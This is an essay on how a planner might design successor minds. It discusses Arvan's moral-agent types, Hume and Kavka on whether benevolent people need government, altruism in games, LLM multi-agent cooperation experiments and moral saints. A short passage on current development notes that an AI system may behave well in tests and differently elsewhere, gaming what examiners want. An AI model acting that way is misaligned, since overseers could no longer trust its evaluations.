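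This depends on a trait benefiting the child in proportion to what it contributes to others. If partners share their output equally, as in the first version of the pairs example, parents who each want the best for their own child will produce the best mix. If bold partners take more than their share, parents will choose too many bold children, even though each choice is right for the child concerned. Changing how people share rewards might then be better than telling parents what children to have.

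A planner who controls the whole population can avoid this problem, but gives up the protection of having many families choose separately and make different mistakes. The planner may make the same mistake across the whole population.

Gyngell and Easteal, in *Cognitive Diversity and Moral Enhancement*, argue that widely available cognitive enhancement would probably make people's minds more different from one another, and they use this to argue for pursuing moral enhancement at the same time. A planner might similarly vary how successors solve problems while ensuring that they all treat one another well.

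### Arvan's three kinds of moral agent

A planner designing minds also has to decide how human their moral thinking should be. In *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, Arvan (2022) distinguishes three possibilities and argues that each is dangerous. He uses "artificial moral agent" loosely to avoid settling which machines are really moral agents.

**Inhuman agents** follow moral rules without understanding them anything like the way we do. Arvan's main example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for a machine that learns people's preferences from their behaviour and tries to satisfy them. Russell would have it ignore any preference for other people's suffering. But the Allied soldiers who landed in Normandy caused suffering, as does a parent who sends a screaming child to her room, and a machine that applied the exception strictly would side against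 both.

Arvan also worries that such a machine might decide we would be happier in a pleasant simulation. He cites a study in which students imagined that their present lives were simulated and that they were really in a maximum-security prison. Only 13% wanted to return to reality. This shows that people sometimes prefer an illusion to a prison, but not that they would want a machine to choose for them.

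**Better-human agents** understand morality somewhat as we do, but their makers remove faults such as selfishness and weakness of will. Arvan objects that removing some faults may magnify others. A selfish, lazy man with a terrible theory of justice may never act on it. Without those faults, he could become a zealot who would sacrifice millions for the theory. People also disagree about what a better human would be like. A strict utilitarian and a libertarian might each regard the other's ideal as a monster.

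One proposal amounts to mixing traits within a single mind. As Arvan describes it, Steve Petersen would give machines many simple goals, like the human goals of survival, comfort and enjoyment, and let them use reasoning to combine these into one overall aim. Arvan replies that reasoning can make goals coherent without making them good, and gives the example of Hitler, whose reasoning he considers broadly coherent.

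**Human-like agents** have something close to our moral psychology, including our temptations. They would probably also be persons with rights, so humans and these agents would have to be kept from dominating each other without enslaving the agents, which would be wrong. Arvan calls this the New Control Problem. Following David Hume and John Rawls, he thinks justice is realistic only between parties with roughly similar powers and needs, but machines may be far more capable than we are.

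Arvan does not claim to have proved any of the three hopeless, and several of his illustrations come from films. His classification is still useful to the planner, because copies of ordinary people would be human-like agents and attempts to improve on them would produce better-human ones. A mix could reduce the danger of zealotry, because a zealot is most dangerous when everyone else is a copy of him and much less so among sceptics, compromisers and people who care more about their families than about any theory.

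A mix could also make the New Control Problem worse. If some successors were much more powerful than others, the planner would have created among them the same inequality that Arvan fears between humans and machines. Varying the successors' temperaments while keeping their abilities roughly equal would be safer. Arvan questions whether justice permits anyone to limit another person's capacities, but a maker has to give a new mind some level of ability, and an equal level is the easiest to defend. Equal abilities among the successors would not protect any surviving humans, however, if every successor were far more capable than they were.

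### Minds made for an unpleasant part

A mix may work well because life is hard for some of its members. Suppose the careful minds are careful because they are always afraid. Their fear makes everyone else safer and happier, so the mix could easily be good on the total view. Because of the non-identity problem, the frightened minds may have no complaint. The arrangement still looks unfair. Human societies pay people extra for unpleasant work and let them go home afterwards, but these minds would get no break from their fear.

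The planner could sometimes avoid the problem. Fear makes people pay attention to danger, but it also hurts, and designers might be able to keep the attention without the pain. Nobody knows whether this is possible for every useful kind of distress. Where it is not possible, versatile minds could take turns being afraid.

Another answer is to let minds change. Arvan cites the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who argue that human-like AI should have self-respect and "a temporally extended opportunity to explore, discover, and possibly alter its values". Many of the frightened minds would presumably choose to become bold. In the pairs example, if caution were painful, too many minds would give it up even when partners shared their output equally. The bold minds would then have to offer careful partners a larger share.

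A good test of whether a mix is fair may be whether its members would keep their roles if they could change them. Careful minds that are free to change, but stay careful because the others make it worthwhile, have little to complain about. But the planner is using the unhappiest members if the mix lasts only because they can't leave their roles.

### Willing servants

It would be cheaper to create minds that want the unpleasant roles. Petersen's view that it could be acceptable to create artificial persons who enjoy serving us is more plausible than it may sound. None of us chose what we first enjoyed. A mind that loves washing clothes satisfies a desire every time it does the laundry, and it is hard to see why this taste would confine it more than a love of the piano confines a musician.

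Balistreri replied that happy servants are still slaves. Arvan raises a related worry about "thought-slaves", human-like minds whose makers have ensured that they will not, or cannot, object to how others treat them.

Whether these objections succeed depends on what the servant wants. A nurse who loves looking after patients can still refuse a third night shift, and she will complain if the hospital cheats her. A nurse who believes that her own pain does not matter will accept the extra shift and the cheating, so her contentment is no evidence that the hospital treats her well. Schwitzgebel and Garza's requirement of self-respect would allow a planner to create the first nurse but not the second.

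Even devoted servants could be a problem if there were a whole class of them. In Plato's *Republic*, citizens are to be told a myth that the god mixed gold into the souls of those fit to rule, and iron or bronze into the souls of farmers and craftsmen. Real hierarchies have relied on similar stories, and people have challenged those hierarchies by showing that the stories were false. In a designed mix, such a story could be true. A servant who wanted to be something else would then lack the talent for it, so the right to alter her own traits would be worth much more to her than equal access to the examinations for other positions.

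### What developers can do now

Developers already try to shape the character of AI systems, though they usually shape one model and run many copies of it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, is a written plan for the model's character. Developers then have to train the model to fit the plan, and Arvan describes three proposed methods. In one, people score a system's decisions and developers adjust it to make decisions that score better. In another, systems debate moral questions and human judges choose the winner. The third, reward modelling, uses human feedback to train a system in a virtual environment.

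All of these methods reward behaviour that people can see. Arvan warns that a system may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere, as some children do when they leave home for college. He mentions the chatbot Tay, which began making racist and genocidal statements less than 24 hours after its release in 2016. Tay was crude by today's standards, but it is also difficult to infer character from tests of more sophisticated systems, which may be better at working out what their examiners want.

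A developer who wanted a mix could train several models separately, or instruct a single model to play the bold partner in one conversation and the careful partner in another. Instructing one model is much cheaper and is the closest available option to the versatile mind. But a model playing a sceptic has had the same training as the copy playing an enthusiast, so it may well have the same gaps in its knowledge.

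The developer should therefore check whether the two characters make different mistakes, not just whether they sound different. Suppose each gets 100 out of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on only about ten. If they are both wrong on 80, the sceptic will miss most of the enthusiast's mistakes.

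## Is benevolence enough to make a society work?

Most people who want to choose better successors hope to make them kinder. Copying exemplars, screening a lottery and designing a mix could all increase benevolence, which here means a settled concern for the good of others and does not include the skill or institutions needed to bring that good about. If benevolence were enough, the planner could start the minds running and leave the rest to them. The philosopher David Hume came close to saying that benevolence would be enough.

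### Hume's generous people

Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagines people who have the same needs as us but care about everyone else exactly as much as about themselves. He thinks they would never have invented property or contracts. Among such people, I would have no reason to bind my neighbour with a promise, because he would already want to help me, and no reason to mark the boundary between our fields, because he would feel my losses as his own. Every man would be "a second self to another", and humanity would live as one family with everything in common. Hume concludes that justice, by which he mainly means respect for property and promises, exists because people's generosity and goods are limited.

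His evidence comes from families, where affectionate members tend to lose track of who owns what. He also mentions religious enthusiasts who tried to hold their goods in common. They went back to private property, he says, because their selfishness returned or had only been hidden.

In a population copied from one kind woman, each mind would almost literally be a second self to the others. But Hume's people have to know what others need as well as care about it, which is manageable in a household. A mind who takes bread from a common store doesn't know whether somebody in the next city is hungrier, and a billion minds could not find out by asking one another. Prices and ration books convey some of this information, so a population might want them even if nobody ever stole.

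Hume sees a related difficulty in giving the most property to the most virtuous people, who would do the most good with it. He thinks an infinitely intelligent ruler could apply this rule, but that it would destroy society among humans, because merit is hard to see and everybody overrates their own. A planner might be able to remove this conceit from our successors, but merit would still be hard to see.

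### Kavka's angels

Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, argues that people who always try to do what is right would still need government, because they have limited knowledge, honestly disagree about morality, and cannot always be sure what others will do. This contradicts the claim in *The Federalist*, in an essay usually credited to James Madison, that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary".

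Kavka notes that angels could agree on every moral principle and still disagree about how far a principle extends or how it applies to a particular case. Suppose a town has one reservoir in a dry year. Half the residents want to water the crops, and half want to save the water in case next year is worse. Neither side is selfish. Each believes children will go hungry if the other gets its way, and the more its members care about those children, the harder they will find it to give in.

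*Force and Freedom* (Ripstein, 2009) sets out Immanuel Kant's view of such disputes, which is that without suitable institutions, nobody is obliged to defer to anyone else's judgement and no private person has the authority to settle a dispute on everyone's behalf. If Kant is right, neither side is entitled to control the reservoir just because it is kind and well informed.

Copies of a single mind would probably have fewer disputes of this kind, at least at first. They would still live in different places and hear different news, and a copy who had just watched a harvest fail might well vote differently from one who had not.

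Coordination is a weaker reason for angels to have a government. Rogers, in *Government Is Not a Necessary Evil*, points out that even people without sin would have to settle which side of the road to drive on, and that neither side is morally correct. But somebody only has to announce a side. Once everybody drives on the left, nobody who cares about other people will want to drive on the right, so the rule needs no police. Kavka uses "government" to mean a body that can enforce its decisions, and his case for one depends much more on moral disagreement than on coordination problems like this.

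### Two agents and two sites

Two perfectly benevolent agents can still get stuck in a bad arrangement. Suppose each of them must choose where to work, site A or site B, and cares only about the total welfare that results:

| | Other agent at A | Other agent at B |
|---|---|---|
| **You at A** | 10 | 0 |
| **You at B** | 0 | 6 |

If both agents are at B, they produce 6 when they could produce 10. But neither can raise the total alone, because moving to A while the other stays at B would reduce it to 0. Both at B is therefore an equilibrium, a set of choices that no one has reason to change alone. Making the agents kinder cannot help, since they already care only about the total.

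Each agent lacks assurance that the other will go to A. If you think the other agent will go to A with probability *q*, going to A yields 10*q* on average and going to B yields 6(1 − *q*), so A is better when *q* is above 0.375. Somebody who has met her colleague at B every morning for a year will put the probability far below that and go to B again. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem, the stag hunt, in which cooperation can pay best, but only if each agent expects the others to cooperate.

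One message would be enough here. Both agents want to end up at A, so neither has a reason to lie about going there. Identical copies might not need the message, because each could reason that the other would reach the same conclusion.

The same similarity is a handicap when the copies need to do different things. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two copies of a language model to collect eight balls together in ten steps without communicating. In one version, a ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. With the randomness in the model's answers turned off, the pair never finished. Both agents chose the same obvious ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again. Calling one Leader and the other Follower made no difference.

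Yuan and colleagues also had each agent predict what its partner would do. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the agents had to choose the same ball, but only about 30% of the time when they had to choose different ones. Random choice is not a good way out either. If ten copies each pick one of ten jobs at random, the chance that they cover all ten is

10! / 10¹⁰ ≈ 0.00036

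or about one in 2,800.

The agents almost always succeeded when each was told to divide the work among the whole team, based on the scene in front of it, and then take the part that matched its own label. Across the whole benchmark, this method had a success rate of 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for the prediction method. The agents shared a goal throughout, so the failures did not come from a lack of goodwill.

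### Why altruists may stay in a traffic jam

Computer scientists have measured how much damage bad equilibria can do. In a congestion game, each driver chooses a route, and each road gets slower as more drivers use it. The price of anarchy is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total delay. A ratio of 1 means that every equilibrium achieves that minimum.

Let α be the weight that each driver gives to everybody's total delay, with the remaining 1 − α going to the driver's own. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, report a result by Caragiannis and colleagues for drivers who each noticeably affect the traffic, on roads where delay rises in a straight line. The worst possible ratio is

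(5 + 4α) / (2 + α)

For selfish drivers, α is 0 and the ratio is 5/2, or 2.5. For drivers who weigh everybody equally, α is 1 and the ratio is 9/3, or 3. Altruists can therefore get stuck in a worse jam than selfish drivers can.

Chen and colleagues explain that altruists accept more situations as stable. A selfish driver changes route whenever it saves her time. An altruist also counts the delay she would cause other drivers on the new road, so she rejects some changes that would have led the whole group to a better outcome a few moves later.

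In an invented example, five minds equally split the 100 a year it costs to maintain an old bridge, so each pays 20. A new bridge would cost only 10 a year. If the minds are selfish, one switches at once because it would pay less even if it paid for the new bridge alone, and the others soon follow. An altruist would stay because switching while the other four kept using the old bridge would raise the total cost from 100 to 110. Five altruists therefore all keep paying for the old bridge. Minds with an α above one half stay, and those with an α below it leave.

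The effect depends on the kind of game, as these bounds from Chen and colleagues show:

| Situation | Selfish agents | Fully altruistic agents |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic with a few large users, worst equilibrium | 2.5 | 3 |
| Traffic with a few large users, best equilibrium | at most 2 | 1 |
| Sharing fixed costs among *n* agents, worst equilibrium | *n* | no limit |
| Traffic with countless tiny users, worst equilibrium | 1.33 | 1 |

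The last row is good news for a planner with a billion minds, because no single mind would much affect the traffic. But a large population still contains small committees and firms with few rivals, where each decision matters. The table also shows worst cases, not forecasts. Chen and colleagues know of no systematic study of which effect dominates in real life.

The row for the best equilibrium is the most useful for the argument about government. Altruists have both better and worse equilibria than selfish agents do, so they have more to gain from somebody who can tell them all to move at the same time.

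### Caring only about the total

The agents in these games are unusual because they care about the total good. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* calls people who always try to do as much good as possible "pure do-gooders", and argues that things might go worse if everyone were like that. Much of what makes life good comes from loving particular people and being absorbed in one's own work. Pure do-gooders would have to suppress these motives or keep acting against them, so the total good could fall even if each of them always chose the most helpful act.

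Attachments also divide the work of paying attention to people. A father who loves his daughter notices that she has stopped eating, while a thousand neighbours who care equally about every child might each assume that someone else has noticed. Equal concern for everyone could still work if the neighbours agreed on who should watch which child, but they would then be acting much like parents to the children assigned to them.

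A planner who wants the greatest total welfare should therefore not assume that the successors ought to share that goal. Minds with ordinary loves and loyalties might produce more welfare. But they would also favour their own friends and children, so they would need Hume's fences and contracts.

### When nobody believes the threat

Kindness can also encourage other people to behave badly. Suppose a man has 10 units of food, which he can store for the winter or use for a party that is worth 6 units to him. His kind neighbour has 20 units stored. If he holds the party, he will have no food in winter, and she will give him 8 units. He then ends up with 14 (6 from the party and 8 from her) instead of 10, she has 12 instead of 20, and their total falls from 30 to 26.

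She would do better to announce in autumn that she will not help, but he would not believe her, because she will not be able to watch him starve when winter comes. Economists call this the Samaritan's dilemma.

A perfectly benevolent man would not hold the party, since he would gain 4 and she would lose 8. He would hold it only if he gave her welfare less than half the weight he gives his own. So the dilemma arises among people who are kind but not equally kind to everyone, including the best people anyone could copy. Even the kidney donors whom Rhoads and colleagues tested gave up less for people more distant from them.

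The economists Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark found that altruism can undermine cooperation between partners in a similar way, because altruists' threats to punish are hard to believe. Suppose helping lowers the helper's payoff by 3 and raises the partner's by 5. Two selfish partners who expect to keep meeting can keep helping each other, because each will stop if the other does. Each gains 2 per round, for a total of 4.

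Now replace one of them with a woman who gives her partner's welfare 0.7 of the weight of her own. His gain of 5 from her help counts as 3.5 to her, which is more than the 3 she loses by helping, so she will help whatever he does. He knows this and stops helping her. He now gains 5 per round and she loses 3, which halves their joint gain to 2. She might withhold her help for a while to punish him, but he only has to wait until she relents.

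### How takers spread

What happens to one generous woman can happen to everybody in a large population. Suppose the members meet in random pairs, and helping again costs the helper 3 and gives the other member 5. If they all help unconditionally, each gains 2 per round. A single taker who never helps gains 5. If minds imitate whoever is doing well, or if their owners run more copies of the highest earners, takers will become more common. As they spread, they still gain 3 more than the helpers, but the average gain falls from 2 towards 0.

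Takers can begin as a tiny minority. If the ratio of takers to helpers grows by 10% each round, it takes about 145 rounds to go from one taker per million helpers to equal numbers. A society of a billion copies of a kind woman would start with no takers, so the danger depends on whether any ever arrive or develop.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual protection, which is to stop cooperating with a partner who seems not to be cooperating. Many humans already behave roughly like this. A planner may therefore get longer-lasting cooperation from a population of somewhat less generous minds.

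In Kavka's version of this argument, nobody is a taker. Some of his angels are "compromisers", who put settling a dispute above getting the result they think right. Others are "uncompromisers", who sincerely rank some other value above settling and hold out for it. When the two meet, the uncompromisers win. Newcomers may then imitate the angels who seem to get their way, until hardly anybody compromises and every dispute becomes a deadlock.

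"Avengers" compromise with everyone except angels who have refused to compromise with them, and can hold out against uncompromisers. Kavka borrows this structure from the biologist Richard Dawkins, and adds that over a very long time such a population might switch back and forth between mostly uncompromisers and mostly avengers. He also considers "guardians", who shun anyone who refuses to compromise with somebody else. Angels who do this are enforcing rules on one another, which is effectively government.

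### Groups of AI agents with a shared resource

Experiments with language models offer a crude test of these ideas, because researchers can tell the models to be kind and then run the same small society many times. In the best-known test, GovSim, agents share a resource, such as a fishery, that recovers if they do not take too much. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), few models in the original experiment kept the resource going, and most failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term consequences of overuse.

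In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave each agent a starting belief, for example that it should preserve the lake for future generations or that it should catch as many fish as possible. Every agent had to eat a fixed amount each round. A run ended when the fish ran out, when any agent starved or after 50 rounds.

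When fish bred slowly, groups of the larger models lasted longer if they started out altruistic. When fish bred quickly, groups of smaller models often lasted longer if they started out selfish, because altruists sometimes caught too little and starved even though the lake was full of fish. In that setting, the choice of model explained about 28% of the variation in survival, while the share of altruists explained only about 2%. The altruism came from a one-sentence instruction, which is a very weak substitute for character, so the share of altruists might explain much more of the variation among thoroughly altruistic minds.

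Shared rules made a clearer difference. When Gupta and colleagues removed both the group's vote on a common rule and the agents' information about how others were doing, groups survived for an average of 16 rounds, compared with 21 across all conditions. Selfish groups that had the vote but not the information lasted 38 rounds.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested larger groups. They asked three models to write strategies for three games, under instructions to be "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial", or to be selfish in one of four similar ways. They played the resulting 9,216 strategies against one another for 20 rounds at a time. Strategies could use the number of agents that had cooperated in the previous round, but not their identities.

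In one game, a group of 64 avoids a disaster if at least half of its members contribute. Every member then gets 2 units, and those who did not contribute keep 1 more, so the group gets 128 units in total if everyone contributes but 160 if exactly 32 do. The benevolent strategies contributed too often, and groups did best when only about half of their members were benevolent. In a game about a shared resource, groups of 64 benevolent strategies from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored only 50% on a scale from the worst possible result to the best, while the other two models' benevolent groups did well.

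Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the instructions of users who earned more. The table shows the population after 2,000 generations.

| Game | Benevolent share, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Benevolent share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

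Small groups probably protect benevolence because some of them, by chance, have only benevolent members, and those groups prosper. A group of 64 nearly always includes somebody who exploits the others. The simulation leaves out reputation and conversation, so it shows what takers can do when nobody can identify them.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found that much apparent kindness in models is habit. Six agents began with 40 units each and had ten rounds to put 120 units into a common pool. If they fell short, a disaster might wipe out whatever they had kept. Four of the five models tested contributed roughly an equal share, 20 units per agent, at every nonzero risk of disaster.

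That is sensible when disaster is likely. When its probability is only 10%, agents who pay nothing keep an average of 36 units, while agents who pay their share keep 20. Four of the five models paid even when there was no risk. When Huynh and colleagues asked them separately which choice paid better, several could work it out, but they hardly changed their contributions. A society of such agents would look admirably cooperative while spending half its wealth on precautions against a small danger.

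The groups were also fragile when members paid exactly the fair share. If one member running a different model stopped paying in the last round, the group often missed the target. Groups that had overpaid could absorb the loss. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that gave the least, because a member who gives less always finishes ahead of the others in the same group. When a population of 30 formed random groups of six, selection favoured a fair contributor at moderate and high risk.

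### Would benevolent minds build what they need?

All of this may underestimate benevolent minds, which could notice these problems and address them. A post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians questions whether people who never act wrongly, and who willingly contribute to public goods, would need a state at all. It describes the philosopher Christopher Freiman's response to Kavka as decisive. Even ordinary humans do a great deal without a state. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) cites research by Elinor Ostrom and others on groups that devised their own rules and monitoring to manage common resources. People who cared more about one another should find this easier.

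The reply is convincing for coordination problems. The agents at site B can hold a meeting, and the altruists on the old bridge can agree to cross the new one from Monday. Nobody has to force them, because everyone will want to keep the agreement.

Disputes like the one over the reservoir are harder to settle. Kavka considers the suggestion that angels would promise to obey an arbitrator. He answers that an angel who values something more than agreement or keeping promises will refuse to promise, or will break the promise when that other value is at stake. If somebody forces the angels to comply, they have a government.

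His answer applies only to angels with that order of priorities. Others might keep their promises even when they thought the arbitrator was wrong. But willingness to accept a mistaken decision is a trait beyond benevolence, and the two often conflict. A mind that believes opening the reservoir tonight would save a child has a benevolent reason to break the rule.

The minds would also have to see in time that unpleasant laws were needed, and pass them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let groups of five agents write laws for a shared fishery as short computer programs and vote on them. Each condition had 40 runs, using eight models. When fish were plentiful, 52.5% of groups without laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 75% of groups with laws, but this difference was not statistically significant after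 correction for multiple comparisons.

When the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, law-making raised the share from 0% to 2.5%. Agents often proposed laws to remove a member, but the others usually voted them down. In a separate test, Rehm put one such law to a vote in different forms. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot named who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the ballot did not show its effects.

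Voting against a friend's removal may be kind, but these agents also protected themselves, so the experiment does not isolate benevolence. It does suggest that a group can understand a problem and draft a remedy, yet be unable to adopt it. A shared reserve worked better. Groups that began with 100 units in a common treasury reached 27.5%, and all five members survived in ten of the 40 runs.

Institutions also depend on honesty, and kind people are not always honest. If every district exaggerates its food shortage a little for the sake of its children, the office that distributes the food will send it to the wrong places. Cooperation also takes skill. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) distinguishes agents that won't cooperate from agents that try to but fail, and finds that clear protocols help the second group. Finally, somebody has to be willing to fine a neighbour, and to keep doing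 so even when it upsets them.

Kidney donors seem fairly ordinary apart from their kindness to strangers, so they may be no better than other people at obeying a mistaken arbitrator or fining a neighbour. A planner could test candidates for promise-keeping and honesty separately. The planner could also give the successors courts, public records and a full treasury on the first day, and let them amend the rules once they had lived under them for a while.

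## Would benevolent successors have good lives themselves?

The planner's successors could be kind, have institutions that work and be exploited by nobody, and still have bad lives. A society can have honest courts and a full treasury while its members get very little out of life, and a kind nurse can save dozens of patients in an epidemic and have the worst year of her life. One possible reason the successors' lives could be bad is that completely unselfish minds may have nothing to want.

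### The emptiness problem

Suppose two friends are deciding where to have dinner, and each wants only to eat wherever the other would like to eat. Neither has a wish that the other could grant, so they may be unable to decide. If one of them happened to like noodles, they would soon have a way to choose.

Unselfish minds could have nothing to help one another with, because if each wants only that the others get what they want, none of them wants anything in particular.

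A model from economics makes the problem more precise. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studies people whose utility depends on their own consumption and on one another's utility. In the simplest case there are two agents, and we can treat utility as welfare. Each agent's welfare *w* is a private part *s*, which comes from things like her own food, music and work, plus *a* times the other agent's welfare:

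*w*₁ = *s* + *a* × *w*₂

*w*₂ = *s* + *a* × *w*₁

As long as *a* is less than 1, the solution is the same for both:

*w* = *s* / (1 − *a*)

If *s* is 1 and *a* is 0.5, each agent has a welfare of 2. She gets 1 from her own life, 0.5 from the 1 that he gets from his, and 0.25 from his pleasure in the 1 that she gets from hers. The series continues, with each term half the one before, and adds up to 2. But if *s* is 0, each agent has a welfare of 0, because neither gets any welfare from their own life for the other to take pleasure in.

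| Concern for the other, *a* | Welfare if *s* = 1 | Welfare if *s* = 0 | Welfare if *s* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| 1 | No solution | Any equal amounts | No solution |

As *a* approaches 1, the echoes fade more and more slowly, and welfare grows without limit. When *a* and *s* are both 1, the equations require each agent to be better off than the other, which is impossible. When *a* is 1 and *s* is 0, they require only that the two agents have equal welfare, and nothing in the agents' lives determines how high it is. Both could have a welfare of 5, or both could have −100.

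Bergstrom asks when systems like this have a unique solution. In this example, the weights an agent puts on everyone else must add up to less than 1, so if a billion minds all cared equally about one another, each could give any other a weight of only about a billionth.

This strange limit on kindness arises only because each agent cares about the other's total welfare, which already includes the other's concern for them. If each cared only about the private part of the other's welfare, *w* would be *s* + *a* × *s*. With *s* and *a* both at 1, each would have a finite welfare of 2. Hume's generous people, who care about everyone as much as themselves, could care in this way. But if *s* is 0, their welfare is still 0, so this change doesn't solve the problem of emptiness.

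The model also raises the question of how the planner should add up welfare. Raising *a* from 0 to 0.9 increases each agent's welfare from 1 to 10 without giving anybody more food or music. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* separates the private part of an agent's welfare from the total, and gives the example of two parents who might split the cost of an expensive toy that is worth 10 to their child. Suppose each parent's half costs 6 and each counts the child's gain in full. Each parent then gains 4, and all three want to buy the toy, although the private parts fall by 2 overall. A planner who added up private parts would forbid a purchase that everybody wants. One who added up totals would count the child's gain three times and get a total gain of 18. A hedonist can accept the larger figure if the parents feel that much delight, but then the planner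 must also count the pain that kind minds feel at one another's misfortunes, as in the last column of the table.

Hardly any real person has an *s* of 0. A planner who copied a kind woman would copy her liking for noodles along with her kindness. The danger is greater with designed minds, whose makers might leave out every desire except kindness because they thought the others were selfish.

### Moral saints

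People who do have other interests may lose them if they try to be as good as possible. In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and says she is glad not to be one. Someone who spends all his time feeding the hungry or raising money for Oxfam has none left for reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving his backhand. Nobody needs any particular one of these to live well, but Wolf thinks a life without any such interests may seem "strangely barren".

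Some good qualities conflict with sainthood even if a saint has time for them. A sarcastic wit has to be somewhat resigned to people's faults, while a saint has reason to look for the best in people. A saint could hardly justify the labour that goes into a duck pâté in pastry when people are starving. Wolf fears that saints will have to be so nice that they become dull or humourless.

Wolf distinguishes two kinds of saint. The Loving Saint is happy when other people are happy, and gladly gives up a fishing trip for them. Wolf suspects that anyone who can give it up so easily never really loved fishing, and so misses a kind of joy. The Rational Saint loves fishing as much as anybody, but stays home out of duty and feels the loss. In Bergstrom's terms, the private part of the Loving Saint's happiness is very small, while the Rational Saint has a normal private part that he ignores. A planner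 who wanted happy successors would prefer the Loving Saint, but a billion copies of him would come close to the emptiness problem.

Wolf concludes that a world of saints would probably contain less happiness than a world where people pursued many different ideals. She doesn't think this excuses utilitarians from helping, because one person can now do far more good by caring for the sick and starving than by becoming more well-rounded. That argument depends on many people being sick and starving, so it would no longer apply in a prosperous digital society.

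*Saints* (Adams 1984) replies that actual saints are nothing like this. Francis of Assisi was eccentric, Gandhi offended many people, and Adams thinks an exceptional capacity for joy is more typical of saints than melancholy. Saints do not try to make every action as good as possible, and they are frankly interested in their own happiness. Albert Schweitzer, whom many regarded as a saint for his humanitarian work in Africa, kept a piano there and played it before he realised that keeping up his skill would help him raise money.

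Adams's saints are attractive, but he attributes their joy to their religion. They trust God to provide for them, so they do not think they must meet the world's needs alone. An emulation of such a person would presumably keep her faith, at least at first. A designed mind with the same concern for others but no such trust might be closer to the Rational Saint. Adams also relies on famous examples, and joyful saints may have attracted more followers and so become better known.

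On the main issue, he largely agrees with Wolf that morality is too narrow to deserve total devotion if it covers only our concern for other people. Neither objects to ordinary benevolence. Nothing suggests that people who donate a kidney to a stranger have to give up personal interests such as playing the oboe.

A planner might therefore give successors hobbies to make them happier and more useful. But a utilitarian saint who plays the oboe must be ready to stop whenever it no longer serves the general happiness, and Wolf thinks this makes his passion weak and rather peculiar. Her argument suggests that successors need to love the activities themselves, even if the planner chose their hobbies for the benefits.

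### When nobody needs rescuing

Brave and caring successors would rarely need to rescue anyone if their society became very safe. Suppose, using invented figures, that each successor has one serious mishap every ten years and each mishap keeps three helpers busy for a day. The average successor would then spend three days of each decade rescuing others and have about 3,650 days for other things.

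How well a benevolent successor copes when no one needs help depends on what it wants. A firefighter who wants people to be safe is glad of a quiet night, whereas one who wants to save people finds it frustrating. Both behave alike during a fire, so a planner who chose exemplars by their rescues could not easily tell them apart. A population of successors that wanted to save others might also start to treat small troubles as emergencies, and many of them could rush to help someone who was only mildly disappointed.

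*Aristotle was right* (Prinzing, 2026) describes two studies of compassion, patience and self-control in daily life, covering 43,164 moments reported by 1,218 people. Adolescents answered questions at random times of day, and adults answered questions about the day before. People felt worse than usual in situations that called for these virtues, such as meeting someone in need. But they tended to feel better than usual when they showed more of the virtues than usual.

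Virtue may therefore help people through bad situations without making those situations worth having. If so, most rescuers would probably feel better in a world with fewer accidents, though some might find it less meaningful. Shiller suggested that makers could build in whatever hardships a good life requires, but arranging accidents for the rescuers' benefit would be perverse, and rescuers who cared about the victims would object. It would be better to give rescuers other things to care about, including difficult work that hurts nobody when it fails, such as mathematics or learning the oboe.

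### Are moral people happier?

Psychologists have only recently tested whether good people are happier, as opposed to whether kind acts feel good. *Are moral people happier?* (Sun, Wu and Goodwin, 2025) measured people's morality by asking others who knew them, rather than asking them to judge themselves. Friends, relatives and partners rated two samples of American students, of 221 and 286 people, and 711 Chinese employees rated their coworkers. For a third study, Americans nominated the most moral, least moral and morally average people they knew, and 281 of the nominees reported on their own wellbeing and named other acquaintances to rate them.

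The raters considered traits such as compassion, honesty, fairness and dependability. In general, people with better moral reputations were happier and found more meaning in life. The result mostly held when Sun and colleagues controlled for religiosity and for how much the raters liked the person, which could have inflated their moral ratings. However, in Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others*, Sun reports the link with happiness for only one of the two student samples.

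*Moral identity in relation to emotional well-being* (Goering, Espinoza and colleagues, 2024) combined 27 studies of moral identity, which is how central being moral is to someone's sense of self. Moral identity had a correlation of 0.27 with emotional wellbeing overall, 0.29 with meaning in life, 0.28 with happiness and 0.15 with life satisfaction.

A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the differences between people. Consider the exemplar from the planner's earlier search, whose goodness was probably about 3.7 standard deviations above average. If the same correlation held for goodness itself, and held that far from the average, her expected wellbeing would be

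0.27 × 3.7 ≈ 1.0

standard deviation above average. That is better than about 84% of people, but there would still be a 15% chance that she was less happy than average. If the planner copied only her, a billion minds might share her gloom.

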